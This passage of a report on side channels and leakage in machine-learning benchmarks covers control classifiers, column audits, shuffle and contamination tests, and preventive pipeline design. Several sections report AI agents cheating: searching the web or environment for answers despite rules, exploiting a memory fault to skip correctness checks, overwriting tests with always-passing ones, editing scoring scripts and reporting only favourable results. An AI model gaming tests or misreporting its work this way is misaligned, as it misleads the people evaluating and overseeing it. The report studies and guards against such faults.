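The instructions worked much better against web searches than against searches of the environment. Between the first and third sets of instructions, the number of runs in which a model searched the web for the solution fell from 161 to 25, while the number in which it searched the environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched their environment under the severe instructions but had not done so without instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues think the rules may have redirected some cheating. The severe instructions also named places where an answer might be, which could have led the models to search there.

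Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the severe instructions. In seven runs, the model mentioned the rule before breaking it. Results for individual models are uncertain because each model tried each task only once per set of instructions. The researchers estimate that a difference of up to four tasks out of 23 could be due to chance.

### A reference answer in GPU memory

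Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer uses language models to write faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs). The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard software library, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Outside analysts tried to verify these speedups but could not.

Sakana AI posted a correction on 22 February 2025, quoted in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025). The company said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

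Tests that measure how fast a new program runs can easily leave the answer in memory. The scorer times the program and checks its output against that of a trusted reference program. If the scorer runs the reference program first, the correct output may still be in memory when the new program starts. If a fault lets the new program return that output, the scorer would be comparing the reference answer with itself, and a program that computed nothing could pass the check with an extremely fast time.

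A system can exploit such a fault without deliberately searching for it. Sakana AI's system used evolutionary optimisation, which produces many candidate programs, keeps those with the best scores and builds on them. If one candidate happened to benefit from the fault, its speed would look like a breakthrough and the system would keep it.

Sakana AI later introduced a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which criticises existing tests for exploitable loopholes and too little variety in their test conditions. More varied inputs can expose a program that works only in special cases, but they would not expose one that returns a leftover reference answer, because the scorer would compute a new correct answer for each input and leave that in memory too.

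## How to test a pipeline for side channels

Researchers found several of the leaks described so far because a score looked too good. A leak that adds only a few points will not raise suspicion, so they have to test for it. Each test isolates or changes one part of a pipeline and can find only the channels that run through that part.

### Control classifiers and chance

A control classifier that sees only metadata should have an AUC close to 0.5. How close depends on the size of the test set. If the metadata carry no information about the label, the standard error of the AUC is

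√[(*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₀)]

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of positive and negative test records. A fixed limit, such as the 0.60 at which Toufah and colleagues stop a study, can therefore be weak evidence in one dataset and strong evidence in another:

| Test set | Positives | Negatives | Standard error | Chance that a clean control reaches 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the local KAU-BCMD copy | 15 | 235 | 0.077 | About 10% |
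| The CMMD D1 test set | 168 | 163 | 0.032 | About 0.1% |

With only 15 positives, a team that ran five unrelated controls on clean data would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one AUC of 0.60 or more. A real channel with a true AUC of 0.65 would score below 0.60 about a quarter of the time. Adding negatives would hardly help, because with 15 positives even an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only to 0.075.

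In the larger test set, scores well below 0.60 also deserve attention. The texture control passed there with a score of 0.5810, 2.5 standard errors above chance. Luck alone would produce a score that high about 1 time in 200. The cause may not be a leak, but reporting only that the control passed would be misleading.

Toufah and colleagues also tried other limits on their 24 results from controls that could stop a study. Sixteen failed at a limit of 0.55, 14 at 0.60, 12 at 0.65, and 10 at both 0.70 and 0.75. The researchers defend 0.60 by pointing out that the scores of controls near chance had a standard deviation of at most 0.022 over 20 random splits. But all 20 splits reuse the same patients, so this figure understates how much the score would vary in a new sample.

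The formula treats every record as independent, but images of the same patient are not, so with many images per patient the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

A high score on the control does not show that another model uses the metadata, as with CMMD's serial numbers. A low score is evidence against a leak only in the information the control received, and only for patterns that its type of classifier can learn.

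### Auditing one column at a time

A simple audit of tabular data measures how much each column reveals about the label on its own. Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, audited Edge-IIoTset this way, a dataset of network traffic from a test bed of industrial sensors and controllers. Researchers use the dataset to train attack detectors and often report accuracies above 99%.

According to the dataset's documentation, researchers should treat seven columns as categories. Each column describes a feature of one network protocol, and most packets do not use that protocol, so the usual entry is a placeholder for an absent value. The dataset's creators processed normal traffic and attacks separately, and in four columns the placeholder became "0" for normal traffic and "0.0" for attacks. Although both mean the same thing, treating the column as text turns them into two categories, one for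 each label.

Galal used three measures:

- Token purity: a token, meaning a distinct entry in the column, is pure if it occurs under only one label. The separation rate is the share of rows that contain a pure token.
- Held-out accuracy: a decision tree learns from that column alone and then predicts the labels of rows left out of its training.
- Normalised mutual information: this measures how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the label, from 0 for no reduction to 1 when each determines the other.

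The results below are for the smaller version of the dataset, which has 157,800 rows:

| Column | Separation rate | Held-out accuracy | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| dns.qry.name.len | 100% | 100% | 0.986 |
| mqtt.conack.flags | 100% | 100% | 0.964 |
| mqtt.protoname | 100% | 100% | 0.965 |
| mqtt.topic | 100% | 100% | 0.965 |
| http.request.version | 39.6% | 84.6% | 0.138 |
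| http.request.method | 38.8% | 84.6% | 0.135 |
| http.referer | 19.4% | 84.6% | 0.078 |

The last three rows show that accuracy alone can miss a leak. Attacks make up 84.6% of the dataset, and trees trained on these columns are only as accurate as one that always predicts "attack". Yet 47% of attacks have an entry in http.request.version that never occurs in normal traffic, and in most of these cases the entry is again a placeholder. Ranking those attacks first gives an AUC of about 0.73, so a control classifier scored by AUC would have caught the leak.

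Purity can miss real leaks and raise false alarms. A placeholder that occurs in 10,000 attacks and one normal row is not pure, so the separation rate ignores it. If every row has a unique identifier, each identifier is pure even when the identifiers are random. Held-out accuracy exposes this false alarm because the test rows contain identifiers that were not in the tree's training data.

Mutual information handles the near-pure placeholder well, but its scores are hard to interpret. Four columns determine the label completely but score below 1, because normal traffic also contains some genuine values and this extra variety lowers the score. In the larger version of the dataset, three of these columns still separate all 2.2 million rows by label but score only about 0.89.

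An audit should read the file as raw text, because a popular data-handling library can convert "0" and "0.0" to the same number. Galal thinks this conversion is one reason nobody had reported the problem.

To measure the effect on scores, Galal trained six classifiers with the documented recipe and again with a corrected one. The table gives their macro-F1 scores. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. A classifier that always predicted "attack" would score about 0.46.

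| Classifier | Documented recipe | Corrected recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.0000 | 0.9503 |
| Random forest | 1.0000 | 0.9343 |
| Decision tree | 1.0000 | 0.9271 |
| Small neural network | 0.99996 | 0.7858 |
| Logistic regression | 1.0000 | 0.7567 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.0000 | 0.6995 |

Galal included naive Bayes as a warning signal. It treats the features as independent within each class and should do poorly on this task, so its perfect score suggested a problem in the data. The corrected recipe uses the same placeholder for every missing value, but it also removes duplicates and changes the way it feeds long text entries to the model. The placeholder therefore doesn't explain the entire drop, though Galal argues that it is the main cause.

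Galal does not claim that any particular published result is wrong, because papers rarely describe their preprocessing in enough detail to tell. Changing the encoding would not have protected those papers, since one-hot, label, ordinal and frequency encoding all gave 100% accuracy from each of the four columns.

Galal also rebuilt the dataset from the original recordings as AgriEdge. None of its seven columns separates more than 2.9% of rows, and the best one predicts the label with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for always choosing the more common label. On a random split, a random forest had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.9988. When Galal left all normal traffic from the industrial controllers out of training, balanced accuracy fell to 0.5083. The drop may reflect a real difference between protocols rather than a leak, but nobody would have predicted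 it from a column audit.

Auditing columns one at a time also misses leaks that depend on a combination of columns. Suppose two columns each contain 0 or 1 at random, and the label is positive exactly when they match. The two columns together determine the label, although neither predicts it alone. A control classifier that receives both columns can detect this leak.

### Changing the order

To test for an order leak, a researcher shuffles the records, keeping each with its label, and compares the scores before and after. If order can affect only the scoring, as when code breaks ties by list position, rescoring the same model is enough. If order can affect training, through batches or through features that depend on neighbouring rows, the researcher has to shuffle before creating them and then retrain. Retrained models differ slightly even with identical data, so the comparison needs several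 runs in each order.

An unchanged score after a shuffle is reassuring only if the shuffle reached the model. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes tests that altered the format of questions to see whether scores changed. On TruthfulQA and on BBQ, another multiple-choice benchmark, none of the alterations reached the code that did the scoring. Nearly all of them did appear in an older piece of code, so anyone who checked there would have thought the test was working. On a third benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, five of the six methods edited the question, but the scorer read only the answer choices. Comparing the model's final inputs before and after the change would have exposed all these failures.

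Comparing results from a random split and a chronological split can reveal leakage through time order. If a sensor takes a reading every second or two, a random split puts nearly identical readings in both the training and test data. A chronological split, which trains on earlier records and tests on later ones, avoids most of this overlap.

A test for one side channel should change only that channel. *AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026) reports two evaluations on data about water quality and simulated attacks. With random splits and labels calculated from the model's own inputs, a random forest had a macro-F1 of 0.9998. With chronological splits and attack labels that did not come from the inputs, no model beat the macro-F1 of 0.465 from always predicting "normal". The second evaluation is more realistic, but it changed both the split and the labels, so the drop does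 not show how much each contributed.

### Shuffling labels answers a different question

Another common check is to reassign the labels to the records at random, retrain and see whether the score falls to chance. This check can completely miss a leak through the order of the records, even though it sounds like a test for one.

In the 200-file archive with all the positives first, file position predicts the label with an AUC of 1.0. Shuffling the labels lowers the AUC to about 0.5, but this doesn't show that the pipeline is free of side channels. Shuffling breaks every link between the label and the rest of the record, whether through content or metadata, so a score based on real signs of disease would have fallen in the same way.

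| Source of a high score | After shuffling the labels | After shuffling the order |
|---|---|---|
| Real signs of disease | Falls to chance | No change |
| Position in a sorted file | Falls to chance | Falls to chance |
| Image width that differs by class | Falls to chance | No change |
| A feature calculated from the test labels | Stays above chance | No change |

Label shuffling can detect only the last fault in the table. With shuffled labels there is nothing to learn, so the pipeline should score well only if test labels are getting into the model. This check would catch Sharma's mistake of replacing categories with their average label, with test records included in the average. The shuffle has to happen before any step that uses the labels, or the check will miss that mistake too.

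Neither shuffle detects the difference in image width, because each image keeps its width when the list is reordered. Detecting it requires a control classifier or a column audit.

Label shuffling can also calibrate a control classifier when the standard error formula does not apply. For example, if each patient has several images with one diagnosis, the researcher can shuffle diagnoses between patients, rerun the control and repeat this a few hundred times. The resulting scores show the range to expect by chance in that dataset.

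To test whether a suspected channel can carry a label, a researcher can assign made-up labels that follow the channel, as Li and colleagues did with the block numbers in their EEG recordings.

### Random order in small samples

Randomising the order of an experiment prevents an order leak on average, but a single small experiment can still be badly unbalanced. A session with four blocks of class A and four of class B has 70 possible orders. In 24 of them, about a third, a block's position predicts its class with an AUC of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25.

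Counterbalancing removes the imbalance by design, but the pattern needs care:

| Order of blocks | AUC, scoring later blocks as B |
|---|---|
| AAAABBBB | 1.00 |
| ABABABAB | 0.63 |
| ABBABAAB | 0.50 |

In simple alternation, each B block comes just after an A block, so a signal that drifts steadily will still favour one class. The third order balances a steady drift exactly. But if every session used it, a model that could infer a block's position could predict the class every time, despite the AUC of 0.50, because the AUC in the table measures only a trend from early to late.

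Researchers can get most of both benefits by choosing at random, for each session, among the eight orders with an AUC of exactly 0.50. This is rarely worth the effort in large samples, because a plain shuffle comes close to balance. In multiple-choice tests, rotating the answer options counterbalances their positions within each question.

### A benchmark's published order as evidence of contamination

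The order of a benchmark's questions can also reveal that a language model trained on a copy of it, because the model may have learned which question follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test based on this.

The test relies on exchangeability, which means that every order of the examples was equally likely when the benchmark's creators published it. A model that has never seen the benchmark then has no reason to favour the published order. The basic version has three steps:

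1. Join the examples into one text in their published order and calculate the log-probability that the model gives to it.
2. Shuffle the examples many times and calculate the log-probability of each shuffled text.
3. Count the shuffled texts that the model finds likelier than the published one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

The *p*-value is the probability that the published order would rank at least this high among the shuffles if the model had not seen the benchmark. If the published order ranks above all 99 shuffles, *p* is 1/100. A *p*-value of one in a billion would require about a billion shuffles.

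Oren and colleagues therefore developed a faster version that divides the benchmark into sections called shards. For each shard, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across shards is above zero. For example, differences of 3, 1, 2 and 2 in four shards have an average of 2 and a standard error of about 0.41, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.008. The *p*-value can be low if the published order scores above the shuffled average fairly consistently across shards, even if more than a few individual shuffles score higher.

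The validation experiment used a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text plus ten test sets of up to about 1,000 examples each. Each test set appeared between 1 and 100 times in the training data. The test detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and some that appeared only twice. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) got a very different result with the same test. At a stricter threshold of 0.001, it reported contamination in every open model it tried except the base version of Gemma. The datasets it flagged included XQuAD, which has several questions about each paragraph. If the published file keeps those questions together, its order is not exchangeable, and a model could assign it a higher probability than a shuffled version without having seen it. Oren and colleagues avoided this problem in their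 validation by shuffling each test set before inserting it. Existing benchmarks may still have it unless their creators shuffled them before publication.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) applied the sharded version to 14 models on four benchmarks and treated any *p*-value below 0.05 as a sign of contamination. Those 56 tests would produce about three such values by chance, on average, even if no model had seen any of the benchmarks.

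The test can also miss contamination. If the training data contained the questions in a different order, or scattered across separate web pages, the model could not have memorized the published order. A single copy in the training data may also have too small an effect to detect. The test also needs the model's log-probabilities, which some companies do not provide. *DyePack* works without them by planting marked examples in a test set, but the benchmark's creators have to add these before releasing the test set.

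*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) evaluated several other detectors on 25 models and found that none could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that auditors who report "no contamination detected" also state their method and what access they had, and that they not present the result as proof that the training data were clean.

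### How often audits find problems

MassSpecGym is a benchmark for identifying molecules from tandem mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments that a molecule breaks into. In *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026) examined the 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark in its first year and found evaluation problems in at least 18 (69%). The abstract of the paper's conference version gives the number as 17.

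This is not a leakage rate, because the count includes faulty code and inconsistent scoring. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of several problems in their own experiments. The percentages below are for correct first answers:

| Problem | Type | With the problem | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer has a different text format from the wrong ones | Procedural side channel | 99.66% | 8.20% |
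| Simulated training data draw on test molecules and their spectra | Leak through the training data | 47.01% | 40.31% |
| A random guesser knows the chemical formula in a task that should withhold it | Leak through the input | 12.98% | 0.43% |
| The scorer also requires the right three-dimensional arrangement, which spectra often cannot reveal | Scoring inconsistency, no leak | 4.97% | 9.05% |

In the first row, a model is given a spectrum and has to pick the right molecule from a list of candidates. The wrong candidates had been converted to a standard text format, while the right answers kept the format of the collections they came from. A classifier that saw only this text, and no spectrum, was almost always right. Two models given the spectra scored 82.41% and 63.89%, but fell to 6.70% and 7.60% once all the candidates had the same format, slightly worse than the classifier did on those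 reformatted candidates.

The order of the candidates can also reveal the answer. When Liu and colleagues ranked them in the order that the chemical database PubChem returned them, the right molecule came first 49.98% of the time, compared with 40.31% for the best valid model in their updated results. PubChem's order seems to favour well-known compounds, which are the ones laboratories have spectra for. This shows that a model could score well without using chemistry, but not that any published model had used the order.

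One recommended test is to replace every spectrum with the same constant value and check that the score collapses. A collapse does not rule out a side channel, because a trained model may fail on such unfamiliar input. Training a new model without spectra gives a more reliable comparison, as the blind baselines did for membership tests.

Another easy test is to change the batch size. One trained model identified 10.73% of molecules when it processed spectra one at a time and 31.75% when it processed them in batches of 24. Liu and colleagues found a code error that let the filler entries used to make spectra in a batch equally long affect the results. However, they could not reproduce the inflated score by following the documented training procedure, so its cause remains unknown. Nobody had to know the mechanism to see from the two scores that something was wrong.

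Some of the auditors helped create MassSpecGym, and some developed models that now lead its corrected rankings. The auditors also published corrections to their own work. FRIGID, a model several of them developed, dropped from 18.29% to 9.05% accuracy after they replaced a component whose training data they had selected using test molecules.

Error rates from other audits are comparable only if they count the same faults. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a review of 100 highly cited papers that found inconsistencies in about 30%. That review checked whether the reported performance figures agreed with one another, so it could flag a paper that has no leak and miss one with a severe leak.

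Even when a leak is real, its rate needs to be compared with the rate in similar data from outside the benchmark. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined tasks in which an agent reads a bug report and finds the file that needs fixing. The report named the right file in 63 of 199 benchmark tasks (31.7%) and in 57 of 199 matched reports from outside the benchmark (28.6%), a difference well within chance. People who report bugs often name the file, so an agent will have this help in real use too. Excluding every pair in which either report named the file removed almost half of the pairs and left mostly shorter reports, so the cleaned test measured performance on a different kind of task.

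### Channels that nobody tested

A pipeline that passes every test on a list may still leak through a channel the list doesn't cover. CMMD's D1 group, for example, passed two controls and then failed a third.

Suppose 20% of datasets have a leak. A team's tests cover the channels behind half of those leaks and catch 90% of the leaks they cover. If a dataset passes every test, the chance that it has a leak falls from 20% to about 12%. Making the same tests perfect would lower this only to 11%, while extending them to cover 80% of leaks, still with 90% detection, would lower it to about 6.5%. The real rates are unknown, but once a test works reasonably well, a team usually gains more by testing a new channel than by refining the old test.

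Some tests can reveal a side channel without anyone having to identify it first. One is to hold out a whole source of data. Another is to check whether a weak model gets a perfect score, which is suspicious whatever the cause. Testing on new data collected by another team using a different procedure can also expose cues that all the original sources share. These tests can show that something is wrong but not what is causing it, so finding the cause still requires a test that changes one thing at a time.

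## How to prevent side channels

Some side channels cannbe fixed once they are in the data, so prevention has to start before data collection. Suppose three hospitals record the heart sounds of 600 patients, twice each. Every patient has either a healthy heart or one of three valve diseases. The team will train a model on the recordings and later publish some of them as a test, in which an AI agent analyses a recording and picks one of the four diagnoses.

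```
COLLECT
  at each hospital, recruit patients with every diagnosis
  record them in random order; recording staff do not know the diagnosis

PROCESS
  for each recording, in random order:
    clean it with the same code and settings   # code cannot read labels
    cut it to 10 seconds, drop the header, set a fixed file time

STORE
  give each recording a random ID
  signals[ID] = recording                  # all that the model receives
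  labels[ID]  = diagnosis                  # separate file
  private[ID] = patient, hospital, date    # for splitting and audits only

SPLIT
  remove duplicates
  put whole patients (or hospitals, or periods) in train or test
  fit scaling and missing-value rules on train only
  shuffle each part with its own seed

TRAIN
  draw batches at random, with no quota per diagnosis

TEST
  run the agent on a clean machine that holds no answers
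  score its output on another machine
  break ties at random; rotate the answer options
```

### Collection and storage

If one hospital supplies all the healthy volunteers, or staff record each disease in a different week, a model can infer the diagnosis from the hospital or the date. No later step can separate the effects of hospital or date from those of disease, as the EEG recordings made in blocks showed. Staff who know the diagnosis may also record for longer when they expect to hear something. The easiest way to keep them blind is to record every referred patient before the scan that settles the diagnosis. If the patients already have a diagnosis, a colleague who makes no recordings can randomize the recording order.

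Processing every class with the same code includes using the same numerical precision and the same placeholder for missing values, even though these details look harmless. A script without access to the labels can't use them to process the classes differently, but it can still process them differently by accident if the recordings arrive in one folder per diagnosis and someone runs it on each folder with different settings. Mixing the files first prevents this.

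The team should keep the patient, hospital and date in a private table instead of deleting them. It needs that table to split the data by patient and to check whether the hospital predicts the diagnosis.

### Removing a field can leave a trace

Dropping a file header or resetting a timestamp removes the cue completely if nothing else depends on it. Differences in recording length are harder to remove. If staff recorded sick patients for about 20 seconds and healthy ones for about 10, padding the short recordings with silence would make all the files equally long, but a model could use the amount of silence as a cue instead. Cutting every recording to 10 seconds removes the length cue but discards half the data from sick patients.

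Resizing the mammograms failed for a similar reason, because it equalised the dimensions but left a difference in texture. In retrosynthesis, the order of the atoms still revealed the deleted atom numbers. It is therefore useful to check whether a model can predict the removed field from the remaining data. If it can still predict which recordings were originally long, the data still contain information about their original length.

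### Splitting before shuffling

How a team should split its data depends on what it wants to claim. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022, survey preprint) counts it as leakage when the test data do not come from the population the claim is about.

| Claim about the model | What must stay on one side of the split |
|---|---|
| It works for new patients at these hospitals | All recordings of a patient |
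| It works at other hospitals | All recordings from a hospital |
| It will work next year | All recordings after a certain date |

With only three hospitals, the middle row allows three different tests, so the estimate will be rough however many patients there are.

A common mistake is to shuffle all 1,200 recordings and put 20% in the test set. About 80% of the test recordings would then have the same patient's other recording in the training data. A model could recognise the patient's heart or the room's background noise and reproduce the diagnosis from the training data. Exact copies are worse. Teams often copy examples of a rare class so that the model trains on them more often. If every rare recording exists five times before a random 80/20 split, a test copy has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one identical copy in the training data. Teams can avoid this by copying after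 the split, and only within the training set.

Shuffling within each part is safe if the seeds are handled carefully. Using one seed for two files can link them, as happened in the Predict AI Model Runtime competition. A guessable seed is also a risk. Suppose a team has 240 hidden test recordings sorted by diagnosis and shuffles them with seed 42, which many programmers use out of habit. An entrant who shuffles the numbers 1 to 240 with the same routine and seed can see where each one lands and undo the team's shuffle, restoring the sorted order. The team should draw the seed for a hidden file at random and keep it secret while the test is in use.

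### Balanced batches

To keep the model from neglecting rare diagnoses, the software can draw each recording independently, with equal probability for each diagnosis. This balances the batches on average, whereas exact quotas for each diagnosis would let the model classify by elimination, as the batches with one image per class did. If several processors share the work and normalise their shares separately, the software should also assign a patient's two recordings to processors at random.

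A test with exactly equal numbers of every class can also inflate scores. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2022) examined transductive few-shot methods, which classify all the test images together. The standard tests were balanced in this way. When the researchers varied the class proportions at random, the accuracy of PT-MAP, a leading method, fell by 18% to 20% on every benchmark with five classes. Some methods did worse than simpler ones that classify each image separately.

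PT-MAP has class balance built in as a constraint, so it did not have to learn the balance from the data. Suppose a method must assign 15 of 75 test images to each of five classes, but the true class sizes are 40, 20, 10, 5 and 0. It can get at most 15 + 15 + 10 + 5 + 0 = 45 right, or 60%, however well it recognises the images.

### Isolating the test environment

Random tie-breaking and rotated options prevent side channels in scoring, but an agent may also find the answers on its machine. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to clear everything left over from earlier tasks, give agents no access to the correct answers, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark.

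Partial isolation can fail completely. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive on the agent's machine. Anyone can list and overwrite the files in such an archive without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Scoring on another machine, with a fresh copy of the tests, would have prevented this.

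Freezing the environment also protects against scores that are too low. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, 13 of 46 browser tasks broke because the live websites changed. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

Developers can catch some faults by running an agent that does nothing. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It passed them because they were impossible by design and the scorer checked only that nothing had changed.

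### Evidence from agent tests

For most of these safeguards, the evidence that they reduce errors comes from a single case in which a leak was fixed. For example, an object detector improved once its software shuffled image regions across processors. Few studies have tested a whole set of safeguards.

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents try to improve published scientific models. In a pilot study, the agents worked in the original code repositories and reported their own scores. They gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting only a favourable part of the test set, editing the scoring script or hard-coding the outputs. The team then hid the test data and had one separate agent score each run and another audit it. The auditors flagged no runs on the resulting 25 tasks. They were probably not just lenient, because auditors from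 three model families had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot.

The comparison can't show which change mattered, because the team changed the tasks and several safeguards at once. The auditors also looked for misconduct, which is different from a side channel in the data. A model that had learned from the format of the right answers without any misconduct, as was possible in MassSpecGym, could pass such an audit.

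Zhu and colleagues applied their own checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, and report that it reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Most of that came from repairing a scorer that accepted an attack if the word SLEEP appeared anywhere in the database log. Another fix, closer to isolation, blocked a route to a server that agents were not supposed to reach and lowered success rates by 10%. The checklist clearly helped, but the 33 points do not measure the effect of isolation.

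### Checksums and split rules

*SynRXN* (Phan, Nguyen Song and Stadler, 2026) is a collection of chemical-reaction datasets whose software implements several storage and splitting rules. Each release lists all its files with their row counts, column names and checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. The software removes duplicates before splitting, including copies written differently, and always splits with seed 42 so that every team gets the same training and test sets. A known seed does no harm here because the labels are already public.

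These rules make results comparable, but they don't guarantee that the data is free of leaks. A checksum shows that two teams have the same file, even if that file is sorted by label. The recommended split is random, optionally keeping class proportions equal, so closely related reactions from one patent could end up on both sides of the split. The collection also stores some reactions with their original atom numbers, which would bring back the retrosynthesis leak if a model received them.

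Atom mapping, one of the two evaluation-only tasks, includes 3,000 reactions sampled from USPTO-50K. The same collection offers USPTO-50K with its atom numbers for another task, so a team that trained on that file could see test answers without breaking any obvious rule. Phan and colleagues report baseline scores for their datasets but no evidence that teams who use the collection make fewer errors.

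### Reporting checklists

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a model info sheet with any scientific claim based on a model. In the sheet, they must argue that the test data do not interact with the training data at any step, that every input is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population of interest.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the sheets alongside their study of civil-war prediction. Of 12 papers with complete code and data, four had errors from leakage, the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models. None of the errors could be found by reading the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan say the sheets would have made all four detectable, but they judged this after finding the errors in the code, so it is not a test of whether authors would expose a leak they are unaware of. For example, an author who does not know that a file is sorted by label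 can honestly write that every input is legitimate.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a false statement in a sheet could reassure reviewers, and that nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data. Their running online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024, more than twice the count in their 2023 article. That rise doesn't show whether the sheets work, because the count depends on how many people look for errors.

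*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader checklist of 32 items in eight groups, one of which covers leakage. Some items in the other groups could also expose a side channel. Authors must report the percentage of missing data for each class, which would have drawn attention to the blank fields in the pneumonia records. They must also describe every change between the raw data and the model's input.

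The best evidence on whether checklists work comes from animal research. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to complete a checklist of what a study should report. No accepted paper in either group reported everything on it. Only one of the 38 items, the details of how the animals were kept, was reported more often in the checklist group (74.1% of papers, compared with 52.1%).

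The journal did not check the completed checklists against the manuscripts, and papers could proceed without a completed checklist. Hair and colleagues cite work showing that reporting in ten *Nature* journals improved relative to other journals after the ten made a different checklist compulsory. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that enforcement matters. Requiring a checklist may still not be enough. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found only three papers with a completed checklist in its sample, and the answers did not always match what the papers reported.

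All of this concerns what authors report, not how many errors they make. Neither the info sheets nor *REFORMS* appears to have been tested in a comparable trial.

### Private tests and deadlines

Competition platforms protect the test. In some Kaggle contests, entrants submit a program, and the platform runs it on hidden data without a network connection. The deadline also helps, because everyone works on the same new problem at once, before its answers can spread.

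Some organisers score submissions against answers that do not exist until the deadline has passed. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest in which 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and biologists supplied the answers over the following months. In the Konwinski Prize, a test of software repair, the organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on problems that developers reported during that time.

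These designs are very effective against memorised answers, but they do not stop a side channel that the organisers create when they prepare the new data. If the organisers sort the new test file by label, a submitted program can predict labels from row numbers even though its author has never seen the file.

### Reproducible tests or secret ones

A test that anyone can repeat has to be public, and a public test can end up in a model's training data. Sculley and colleagues argue that a fixed benchmark cannot offer both reproducibility and protection from leaks, and that researchers should choose protection. Their rule of thumb is that test data have leaked once someone puts them online or sends them to a model over the internet. As evidence, they report that every major language model they tested had detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets.

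Keeping test questions hidden is hard with the models that people most want to compare. Many commercial models run only on their developers' servers, so using a hidden test even once means sending the questions to a company with an interest in the result. Evaluators must then either trust the company not to keep the questions or write new ones each time.

The main argument for public tests is that outsiders can inspect them. Toufah and colleagues could find the image sizes in KAU-BCMD because they had the files, and Kapoor and Narayanan needed the code and data to find the civil-war errors. A hidden test may contain equally bad side channels that only its owner can notice. Secrecy can also fail unnoticed. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams found and used a research paper that described the hidden test data and included a graph of it.

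Public tests have also stayed more reliable than many people expected. Sculley and colleagues cite work in which researchers collected new test images for ImageNet after years of heavy use of the original test set. Models ranked in almost the same order on the new images as on the old ones. But those models had trained on a fixed set of images, so the result is little evidence that public tests stay reliable for language models that train on much of the internet.

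They also answer the objection that a deadline shuts out good ideas that come late. They argue that combining the entries of a finished contest hardly ever improves on the winner, so the entrants must have extracted nearly all the useful information in the data. But this shows only that the entries had similar limits, and a method nobody had thought of by the deadline could still do better.

The case for publishing a test is stronger when the concern is side channels than when it is contamination. Publication makes memorisation more likely, but it does not create an association between a file's name and its label, and it lets thousands of people look for such an association.

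Several compromises keep some of the advantages of both publishing and withholding test data. FACTS Grounding publishes half of its test set and keeps the other half private. If a model scores much higher on the public half, it may have been trained on that half, but a side channel present in both halves would not cause such a gap. LiveBench adds questions regularly and releases them only later. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the data and scoring code while taking measures against contamination.

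Organisers who keep a test secret can still publish the code that prepared it and the results of their control classifiers. They can also publish a checksum of the hidden file, which lets others confirm later that nobody changed the answers. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise an entrant could work out a short answer key by checking every possibility against the checksum, and ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 combinations.

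### Cost and priorities

The easiest safeguards take a few lines of code: mixing the classes before processing, assigning random identifiers, resetting file times, splitting by patient and breaking ties at random. They add almost no work to a new project, so there is little reason to wait for evidence of a leak before using them.

Reporting takes more time. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) calls info sheets a low-effort solution, while Kapoor and colleagues concede that another set of standards may seem burdensome, but neither source gives the number of hours required.

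Rebuilding existing tests takes a lot of work. Zhong and colleagues report "substantial human effort" in preparing 20 benchmarks. They had to reproduce each published result, and two reviewers then rechecked every task. Three of the benchmarks needed a training procedure that was missing from the original release. Tests with fresh questions cost money for as long as they run, and many fields have no steady supply of new data.

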